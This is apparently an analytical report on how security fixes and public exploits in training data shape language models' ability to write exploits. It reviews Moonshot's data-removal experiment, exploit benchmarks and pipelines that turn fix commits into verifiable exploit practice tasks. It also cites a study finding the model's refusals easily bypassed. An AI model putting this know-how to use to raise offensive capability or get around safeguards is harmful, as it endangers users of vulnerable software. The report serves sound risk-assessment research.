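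No published experiment appears to train one model on equal amounts of fix and exploit data and then test both skills by running the patches and exploits it writes. Enough public data should exist for such an experiment. By the earlier estimate, about 5,200 of the CVEs in MoreFixes have some kind of public proof of concept, slightly more than the Cisco training set contains. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the fixes for those CVEs and another on the exploits, then have both copies repair and attack flaws disclosed after training.

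Each copy's results on the skill it wasn't trained on would be the most informative. If the copy trained on fixes also became much better at exploitation, the shortage of public exploits would matter less than the counts suggest. Li and colleagues tested their model only on detection, and Chen and colleagues tested theirs only on exploits, so neither study shows whether this happens.

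## What happened when security data were removed

Most of the experiments with added data used small models. To find out how much a strong model depends on security data, a developer has to train it with and without them. Moonshot reported such a comparison in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can now download. Removing security data lowered the model's score on an exploit-writing test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent.

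### Moonshot's comparison

K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

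For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model works as an agent and receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it must run code of its choice on the target within three attempts, with defences switched on. This is much stricter than requiring a crash, and much better evidence of skill than another model's grade based on reading the exploit.

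A version trained without removing the security data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's figures for two other open models, 33.3 per cent for the original K3 and 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. K3's score is close to the 32.2 per cent that *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports from British and American government tests.

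*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it did not want its open weights to push the absolute frontier of cyber capability. On Moonshot's own test, the version with the security data left in would have beaten DeepSeek's model, but the released version does not.

### How much of the improvement survived

Measured in percentage points, the model gained 57.2 over K3 when the security data were kept and 47.7 when they were removed, or 83 per cent as much.

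The loss looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. Odds, the number of successes per failure, reflect this doubling. K3 had odds of about 0.5, the version without the removal had 9.5, and the released model had 4.3. Training therefore multiplied the odds by about 19 without the removal and by about 8.5 with it. On a logarithmic scale, which turns these multiplications into additions, the improvement with the removal was 73 per cent of the improvement without it.

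| Measure | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro without removal | K3.1 Pro as released | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 33.3% | 90.5% | 81.0% | 83% |
| Log-odds of solving a task | −0.69 | 2.25 | 1.45 | 73% |
| Success per attempt, if attempts are independent | 13% | 54% | 43% | 72% |

The two scales give different results because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. A model that solves four tasks in five has only the hardest fifth left, so even a large improvement in skill adds few points. Log-odds stretch out the top of the scale to allow for this. Suppose Moonshot had used a harder test, on which the version with the security data solved only half the tasks. The same proportional loss in odds would have lowered the score to 31 per cent, a drop of 19 percentage points instead of 9.5. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, uses a scale of this kind for cyber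 ability, on which 400 points represent a tenfold change in the odds. On that scale, the removal reduced K3.1 Pro's gain of about 510 points by about 140.

Allowing three attempts also hides some of the loss, because a weaker model can fail once and still succeed on a later attempt. The last row of the table gives an estimated success rate for a single attempt, assuming that all three models had three attempts, that every task is equally hard and that attempts are independent. The last two assumptions are too simple, but the estimate suggests that a test with one attempt would have shown a wider gap.

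Points better measure how many of these flaws the released model can exploit. Log-odds are probably better for estimating how much the security data contributed to the model's skill, because they depend less on how hard Moonshot made the test. But using them still assumes that removing the data had a similar proportional effect on easy and hard tasks, which may be wrong.

### Possibly two tasks

The test may also have had very few tasks. Moonshot's four scores match 19, 18, 17 and 7 successes out of 21. If each score is the share of tasks solved and the test had fewer than 200 tasks, the number of tasks must be a multiple of 21. It could have been 42 or 63, but if it was 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the security data were removed.

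A difference of two tasks is weak evidence of a loss. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a two-thirds chance of a gap at least this large even if the removal had no effect. The true loss could also be much larger than the measured one. With 210 tasks, the same percentages would be good evidence of a real decline.

The improvement over K3 is much better supported. An increase from 7 tasks to 17 is very unlikely to be luck, even on a test this small. The model clearly became much better at exploitation despite the removal of security data, but the figures of 83 and 73 per cent may be more precise than the test justifies.

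### Where the remaining skill came from

Moonshot's account best fits the explanation that general coding and debugging skill carried over to exploitation. The company removed the security data it had identified as the source of the improvement but kept the general coding tasks, and most of the improvement remained. If the models had learned exploitation mainly by practising it, removing the practice tasks should have reduced the improvement much more.

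The result is weaker evidence against the idea that models learn from worked examples. Public exploits for hardened targets were already rare, so if that idea is right, removing them should reduce performance on those targets only slightly. The removal might have reduced performance more on common website attacks.

Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came with broad coding data. That seems too strong for the version that kept the security data, since its reinforcement learning included security tasks. The conclusion fits the released model better, provided the security data were thoroughly removed.

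Coding skill rose much less than exploit skill, which is a difficulty for the transfer explanation. On a company test of long coding tasks, Moonshot AI reports an increase from 55.95 per cent for K3 to 61.2 per cent for K3.1 Pro, or about 5 points, compared with 48 on exploits. The two gains needn't match, because the tests differ in difficulty and because a small general improvement can have a large effect on a task with many steps. If an exploit takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the exploit 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes it 82 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes particularly large gains for K3.1 Pro on work that requires repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision.

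A score that counts only complete exploits can't show which steps the removal affected. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into successive steps, from executing one faulty line to controlling the target. If Moonshot had scored its models this way, it could have shown whether the released model failed at an early step or only at the last one.

### What the removal may have missed

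It is hard to say which data are "security-related". An exploit for a named CVE clearly is, but the fix for the image reader's missing length check is harder to classify, because the developer may have described it as handling long captions properly. A filter that looks for security terms would leave that commit in the training data, along with any fixes that developers disguised on purpose, and the model could still learn from them how programs fail. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where finding out why a C program crashes is ordinary debugging but also teaches the model much of what an exploit writer needs to know about memory.

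Maier notes that the launch post includes no details about the training data that would help explain the model's gains. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Moonshot removed security fixes, exploits or both, which limits what the experiment can show about the data imbalance.

The removal may also have come too late. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks and whose pretraining data probably included public exploits and advisories. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* mentions removal from the "training corpus", which could include pretraining, but Maier gives more detail and mentions only mid-training and reinforcement learning. If Maier's account is complete, Moonshot withheld further security data from a model that had probably already been trained on some. A model trained without such data from the start might do much worse.

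### Outside tests and fine-tuning

The exploit test is internal, so other researchers can't rerun it. They have been able to download the model since early November, but no outside group appears to have published a test of its exploit skill by early December. The closest study, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that users could easily get around the model's refusals, including refusals to help with cyberattacks. That matters for misuse, but the study didn't measure how good the model's exploits are.

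Moonshot has released only the filtered model. Outsiders can check the 81.0 per cent figure on other tests, but even with a full test of exploit skill, they would need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison and measure the effect of the data.

They can still fine-tune the released model on security data and see how much its score rises. OpenAI ran a similar experiment before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train the model on hacking-competition challenges. The trained model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3. Moonshot has reported no such test for K3.1 Pro.

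The cost of reversing the removal therefore remains unknown. In Moonshot's comparison, a model built on K3 reached 90.5 per cent with the security data included throughout, but adding the data afterwards may take more of it, or less. The released model already solves most of the tasks, so it probably has less to learn than the small models in earlier fine-tuning experiments. But reinforcement learning on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is expensive, and whoever does it must first build or obtain the practice tasks.

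### The comparison with biology

Filtering worked much better in a study of hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords. This removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of those in the next stage, including plenty of harmless science. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so the result wasn't simply due to less training.

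The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. They first removed questions that a model could answer by guessing, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

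O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. They fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text over 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Knowledge may be easier to withhold than skill. A model can't infer the result of a particular virology experiment from general science, so removing every document that reports the result withholds it. Exploitation overlaps heavily with programming, and an agent can fill gaps in its training by running the program and observing what happens. To remove that ability, a developer might have to remove much of what makes the model useful for coding. A keyword filter as strict as the biology one would probably discard a lot of ordinary code,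 since words such as "buffer", "overflow" and "authentication" appear in all kinds of software.

But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of pretraining, whereas Moonshot apparently did so only later. O'Brien's team also used models about 400 times smaller, and tested whether they could recall facts, not whether they could carry out a long laboratory task.

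The form of the test may explain much of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an open-book exam of 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Moonshot's exploit test is closer to this exam than to the closed-book one, because the agent gets the source code and a hint about the flaw. K3.1 Pro might be bad at recalling the details of old vulnerabilities and still be able to exploit new ones when given the code.

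For open-source software, an attacker can give the model much of the same material, because the source code is public and the advisory and fix commit often are too. Filtering may therefore limit what a model knows about past attacks more than what it can do with a flaw whose description and fix are already public.

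## What tests of finished models show

A model that exploits flaws mainly by recalling published exploits should do much worse on flaws that became public after its training data ends. Outsiders can test this without seeing the data, because developers usually announce a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the data contain little or nothing. Two studies have compared success rates on flaws made public before and after that date, and neither found a clear drop. Published material still helps models a great deal when it is included in the prompt.

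### Flaws newer than the training data

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could produce an input that triggers each of 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, given the flaw's description and the source code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the nine models, succeeded on 11.9 per cent of the flaws disclosed before its knowledge cutoff and 12.1 per cent of those disclosed after it. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7 per cent of the flaws disclosed before its cutoff and 5.6 per cent of those disclosed after it.

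GPT-4.1's apparently large drop is probably based on very few successes. All but 139 of the flaws belong to an older collection that ends in July 2024. If the later group had about 139 flaws, GPT-4.1 triggered eight of them, compared with the 13 or 14 expected from its earlier rate. Chance could easily produce that difference.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful comparison, using newer models. It tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex on 100 Linux kernel flaws that researchers had already exploited for kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for such exploits. Many of the exploits are public, along with written explanations, so a model could have learned the answers to the older ones in training. Both versions were given the commit that fixed each flaw and had no internet access. The stronger version crashed the kernel for 34 of the 58 flaws fixed before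 its cutoff (58.6 per cent) and 22 of the 42 fixed afterwards (52.4 per cent). The weaker version's rates were 48.3 and 45.2 per cent.

Neither drop is statistically significant, and the older and newer flaws were similar in type. But the groups are so small that the stronger model's results are also consistent with a true drop of up to about 25 percentage points. The study therefore shows that a model can trigger about half of such flaws without having seen their exploits, but it doesn't rule out that having seen them helps moderately.

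Pu and colleagues also compared results by how much the commit messages revealed. The stronger model reproduced six of the eight flaws whose messages explained how to trigger them, and six of the thirteen whose messages mentioned no problem that a user could trigger. The samples are tiny, but the results fit Mozilla's view that disguising a patch no longer hides much.

Both studies counted crashes, the easier part of exploitation and the part where a fix helps most. Evidence about complete exploits for new flaws is more limited. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and asked for an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Their main results don't separate the flaws by date, but the researchers describe one case in which GPT-5.4 exploited a flaw reported after the model's cutoff. The flaw was in V8, the JavaScript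 engine in Google's Chrome browser. Several of Chrome's defences were off in that test, and GPT-5.4 failed when the researchers turned them on.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a larger test of complete exploits, in which it gave its models recent security patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the flaws became public in January and February, after the models' training cutoffs. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, built working exploits from 8 of the 18 Firefox patches. Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of 21 flaws and turned 8 of them into exploits that gave the attacker higher privileges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed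 it with 13 flaws, and Opus 4.8 with 15.

Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Attackers had used all 12 in real thefts that were reported after every tested model's training cutoff. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 in simulation, with up to eight attempts at each.

These results make it almost certain that the strongest models can do more than repeat exploits they have read. But the models may still need published exploits, because they could learn general methods from exploits for older flaws and apply them to new ones. Lee and Brumley saw signs of this in ExploitBench, their test on 41 known V8 flaws. The agents drew on familiar ways of attacking each type of flaw, much as a human researcher would, and worked out the details from the patch.

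The V8 flaws are public and people have written about exploits for them, so an agent might also have remembered a complete answer. Lee and Brumley made a remembered answer less likely to work by running each submission several times with the contents of memory rearranged. This causes exploits with fixed memory addresses to fail, and a copied exploit might contain such addresses. The agents submitted 429 files with fixed addresses, and none earned credit. The researchers still don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

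Mythos Preview seems to have gone beyond the public record in at least one case. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee's account of an exploit by the model that followed a plan Lee had once discussed privately with the original exploit's author. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about the technique.

### Published material in the prompt

Users can also give a model a published exploit directly. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 45 tasks based on 40 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task asks for one building block of an attack, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. The researchers tested 11 combinations of model and agent software. In one round the agents got a description of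 the flaw and its fix, and in the other they also got a proof of concept.

The proof of concept tripled the success rate, from 7.5 to 22.8 per cent. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 31 tasks, up from 15. On Windows, the 11 combinations together succeeded in 33 of 220 attempts, up from 3, and on Linux in 80 of 275, up from 34. The larger relative gain on Windows makes sense if a proof of concept helps most where the fix is hardest to read, although the two sets of tasks also differed in their tools and limits.

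The weakest models gained little. Claude Haiku 4.5, run in Anthropic's own agent software, solved nothing in either round. An agent that has a trigger still has to gain control over memory.

Only three of the 40 flaws became public after the models' cutoffs, so many of the proofs of concept were probably available while developers were collecting training data. The agents still did far better when given a copy, so whatever the models retained from training was much less useful than the document itself.

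In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced 100 flaws in open-source web applications by hand, which took more than 600 hours. They then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for a proof of concept for each flaw, giving the models more material at each stage.

| What the model had | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
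| Description of the flaw | 8% | 8% |
| Description and fix | 13% | 20% |
| Description, fix and the full files that the fix changed | 21% | 34% |
| Further context from the rest of the program, at the level of functions | 38% | 54% |
| Adaptive prompts, with worked examples and feedback on failed attempts | 68% | 72% |

The flaws date from 2017 to 2024, so the models' training data probably covered many of them. A model that had memorised an exploit should have been able to reproduce it from the description, but this worked for only 8 of the 100 flaws. Access to code mattered much more. Most failures happened because the model lacked information about how to reach the vulnerable page, such as where files are in the application.

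The last row gives some support to the worked-examples explanation, since the improved prompts included examples. But they also included step-by-step reasoning and feedback, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. GPT-4o gained the most from the improved prompts and almost caught up with DeepSeek-R1.

The National Vulnerability Database and Exploit-DB have since accepted 23 of the generated proofs of concept. Unlike many of the AI-generated fakes on GitHub, these passed the archives' checks, so the record now also includes useful model-generated entries that later models may learn from.

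Both models in the web study are old, but newer ones also reuse published exploit techniques. The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to restricted environments. K3 built its own tools, diagnosed its mistakes and checked each stage before starting the next.

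For a model like this, the number of public exploits may matter less than whether there is one good example of each general method, because the model can adapt that example to many targets. The shortage of public exploits would then limit the model most on methods that have no good public example.

### Similar coding skill, unequal exploit skill

CyberGym provided early evidence that models with similar coding scores can differ in how well they exploit flaws, which suggests that exploitation is not just another use of coding skill. Three open 32-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned by their developers for software engineering, did well on the SWE-bench repair test, but each triggered fewer than 2 per cent of CyberGym's flaws. However, these models were small and narrowly trained, so their SWE-bench scores may have overstated their general coding skill.

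The leading models of spring 2026 also differed widely in their results. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley gave nine models the patch for each V8 flaw, but no exploit, and left Chrome's usual V8 defences on, including a sandbox that confines damage to one region of memory. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns. The table shows, for six of the models, the number of flaws out of 41 on which each model reached each stage.

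| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

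Nearly every model could use the patch to find the faulty code, and most could trigger the flaw in a fair number of cases. Their results differed at the later steps, which a fix doesn't show and which have the fewest public examples. The worked-examples explanation predicts this pattern, but these steps are also the hardest, so difficulty alone could produce it.

Extra help from the software around the model made little difference. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. Prompting models that got stuck or stopped early helped GPT-5.5 gain control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse.

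Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the most debated case. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testing institutes, gives it 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. These scores include credit for partial progress. K3 did not manage to run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so with about 20.

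K3 did somewhat better at attacking a simulated company network with no active defenders. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so filters on the finished models don't explain the gap.

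### The distillation hypothesis

The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned general skills from another company's model without learning to exploit. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so a developer who collected Fable's answers would get plenty of programming and agent work but few exploits. A model trained on those answers might code well but still be poor at exploiting vulnerabilities.

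Tests of the filters on another company's model make this more plausible. Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88.2 per cent of them before the agent had used any tools. Anyone using ordinary prompts through the model's ordinary public interface would therefore have collected very few exploits.

If the hypothesis is right, it counts against the transfer explanation, which holds that exploit skill comes from debugging, memory analysis and long agent tasks. Filtered outputs would still contain a lot of all three. If a model trained on them still couldn't exploit V8, that would be evidence that exploitation needs its own examples or practice.

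However, there are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The accusation is unproven, and nobody outside Moonshot knows what share of K3's training data, if any, came from other models. Other models also show the same pattern. When Lee and Brumley tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Opus 4.7 in May, neither had run code on any of the 41 flaws. Anthropic had no need to train Opus 4.7 on filtered outputs, so a model can be strong at coding and fail at the top level of ExploitBench for other reasons.

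Irregular offers one such reason, having found that K3 lagged more in reliability over long tasks than in basic security knowledge. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and it recovered from failed attempts better than GLM-5.2, its main open rival. On open-ended research against real targets, it made progress but never produced an attack that Irregular could verify. Since small errors add up over a long exploit, weaker reliability alone could explain much of the gap.

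The experiments with strange programming languages support the same conclusion. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, did far worse than GPT-5.4 in these languages despite a similar score on a standard coding test. No safety filter blocks requests for Brainfuck, one of these languages, so a large gap on unfamiliar technical work can exist that filtering did not cause, and standard coding tests can fail to reveal it.

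Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro much better at exploitation within three months, even without the security data it had removed. This suggests that K3 lacked further general training at least as much as it lacked exploits to train on. Researchers could test the distillation hypothesis properly by comparing K3 with the leading models on harmless tasks that are as long and unfamiliar as exploitation. If K3 fell equally far behind on those, filtering would not be needed to explain its weakness at exploitation.

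### Months behind the leaders

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading models suggest a larger gap in security than in other areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated a general lag of about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The Decoder cites an earlier British government estimate of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

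The difference between Epoch AI's figure and Raschka's does not measure the delay caused by missing exploit data. Epoch AI's estimate is for cybersecurity, while Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They also compared different models. Raschka's best open model was K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released a week after Epoch AI published its estimate and which is far better at exploitation than K3. That release may explain some of the apparent difference between security and everything else.

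A model a few months behind the leaders can also appear to lack an ability if the leaders have just improved quickly, as they had in security. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits, even in simulations with most defences disabled. A model six months behind the leaders in July would therefore probably have scored close to zero on complete exploits, as K3 did, regardless of its training data.

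### Exploit skill without targeted training

The best-known example of that rapid improvement is Mythos Preview. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It had exploited Firefox only twice in hundreds of attempts. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported rerunning the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

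The 181 successful attempts may involve far fewer different flaws. Jang and colleagues also note that the test left out the browser's defences. But other results show the same jump. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control, on ten fully patched programs.

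Full-featured public exploits appear too slowly for their number to have grown much between the two models. New public examples therefore can't explain the rise from 2 successes to 181, although a better model may have learned more from the same examples. The rise also means that a wide gap between one model's repair and exploitation abilities is poor evidence that public data sets a lasting limit.

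Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the improvement to general progress in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at patching. This is the most direct statement from a developer in favour of the transfer explanation, but it only rules out explicit training for these capabilities.

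A developer could truthfully say that it never set out to train exploitation, even if the training data contained exploits and tasks that teach related skills. Data drawn from a large share of the public internet and public code probably includes Exploit-DB entries, advisories and thousands of fixes, even if nobody chose them to teach exploitation. The developer might also include tasks such as finding memory errors, reproducing crashes or solving hacking puzzles because they are good coding exercises with automatic checks. Such tasks would train much of what exploitation requires.

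Some reports have dropped these qualifications. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own. Anthropic also hasn't published a comparison like Moonshot's of the same model trained with and without security data.

OpenAI's models improved about as quickly as Anthropic's. In the ExploitGym results that Wang, Schiller and colleagues published in May 2026, GPT-5.4 produced 54 exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. An exploit counts in the table below only if it used the intended flaw and ran unauthorised code within two hours. The researchers first tested the models with the main defences off, then turned them on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

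| Model | Exploits, of 898 | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

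Some of these differences have little to do with skill. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but scored lower, because it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The researchers had arranged for the companies' external filters to be off, but this did not remove any tendency to refuse that the models had learned in training.

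The ranking of the top two models also depends on the test. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel flaws as Mythos Preview. The totals are close when they include exploits that used some other flaw, with 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. But on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 V8 flaws to run its own code, while GPT-5.5, without OpenAI's coding tool, did so with none.

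OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 on more kernel tasks, and Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview on more browser tasks. It is equally possible that the models were trained on different code, or that one is better at long browser exploits for reasons unrelated to security data. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because neither company has disclosed its training data or tasks. The two models also differ in many other ways that affect their scores, and no comparison of finished models can hold those constant.

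The cutoff tests avoid some of this problem by comparing each model with itself, but they only measure how much it helps to have seen the exploit for a particular flaw. They would give the same result for a model that had learned its general methods from thousands of older exploits and for one that had worked them out through practice. ExploitBench and ExploitGym also test only attacks, so they don't measure how well the same models can repair the same flaws. Researchers could add repair tests without the developers' help, since each flaw already has a public fix, but they would need to check the patches much more thoroughly than by rerunning one crashing input.

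## How exploit training data can be manufactured, and at what cost

Developers can use the large public record of fixes to give a model practice in exploitation, a skill with few public examples. If they can rebuild the software from before and after a fix commit, a program can run the same input on both versions and count it as a success if it breaks only the old one, as CyberGym does.

### Turning fixes into practice tasks

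AI companies already use this method for ordinary bugs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's developers turned pull requests that answer bug reports into tasks for a coding model. Each task has a check that must reliably distinguish the buggy version from the fixed one. An agent often has to reproduce a bug before fixing it, so similar tasks could have given K3.1 Pro some practice in triggering flaws even after Moonshot removed the security data.

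For security flaws, the main obstacle is rebuilding old software, which often depends on other software that has since changed or disappeared. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on many generated inputs and reports the crashes. In the paper's comparison, existing methods failed to build 63 per cent of the old versions. The paper's own system reproduced 81 per cent of the vulnerabilities it attempted, a total of 6,138 across 311 projects. For each, it provides a flawed build, a fixed build and an input that triggers the flaw. An earlier team working by hand spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 vulnerabilities, about ten hours each.

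These are all memory errors in C and C++ programs that show up as crashes. The listed fix is sometimes wrong. Mei and colleagues confirmed that 89.4 per cent of the fixes they located do repair the flaw. They also found wrong information in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records, and more than 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed but nobody had repaired. A check that relied on one of these false fixes would reject a correct answer, because the input would still crash the "fixed" version.

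Researchers can also replace the crash check with a stricter one. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues took most of their ordinary programs from CyberGym, which draws on ARVO. They rebuilt the programs without the tools that halt a program at its first memory error, because those tools also stop exploits. They then placed a secret string where only code with unauthorised privileges could read it. An agent that submits the right string has almost certainly taken control, but it may have used a different flaw from the intended one, so another model reviews its method.

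Some flaws in ExploitGym had no public triggering input, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and then checked it by hand. The original crash files for many V8 flaws are private, but the researchers recovered inputs from tests that the developers had included with the fix. Even with these inputs, only 185 of 403 candidate V8 flaws made it into the benchmark. Mozilla delays publishing its tests to prevent people from reusing them this way.

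### Automated reproduction of known vulnerabilities

OSS-Fuzz covers only flaws that caused crashes in its own tests. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) starts from CVE records instead. Its system, CVE-Genie, uses several AI agents to gather public information about a vulnerability, install the affected software, write an exploit and write a program that checks the exploit. It reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025. They cover 141 CWE categories and 22 programming languages, a much wider range than ARVO's.

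The hardest step was installing the software. In a trial with 60 CVEs, the best model set up the software for 32. The system then produced 16 valid exploits, and working checks for 15 of those. Repeated attempts raised the totals, mostly because installations that failed at first succeeded later. OpenAI's o3, working alone with the same tools, reproduced none of 15 CVEs that the full system could handle.

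Agents can use a public fix to produce a new proof of concept even when the advisory is missing. Ullah and colleagues removed the advisory for a flaw in a Python library that reads database queries. The agents worked out how to trigger the flaw from the fix commit, with the help of a test the developer had added. This took nine minutes and cost $0.67. It is a single case and an easy one, since the exploit only causes a denial of service and needs no control over memory.

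Later systems do better on some collections. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) reports reproducing 82.9 per cent of the JavaScript vulnerabilities in SecBench.js. It reports a rate of 54.3 per cent on PatchEval, a set of vulnerabilities that security experts had reproduced by hand.

Ullah and colleagues didn't train a model on CVE-Genie's output. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, used tasks from a similar system to train a model, but to repair vulnerabilities rather than exploit them. They turned CVE records into more than 1,000 tasks, each with the flawed software, a reference fix and two sets of tests. One set must fail before the fix and pass afterwards, and the other confirms that the software still works. Each task took an average of 48 minutes to produce, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that experts report.

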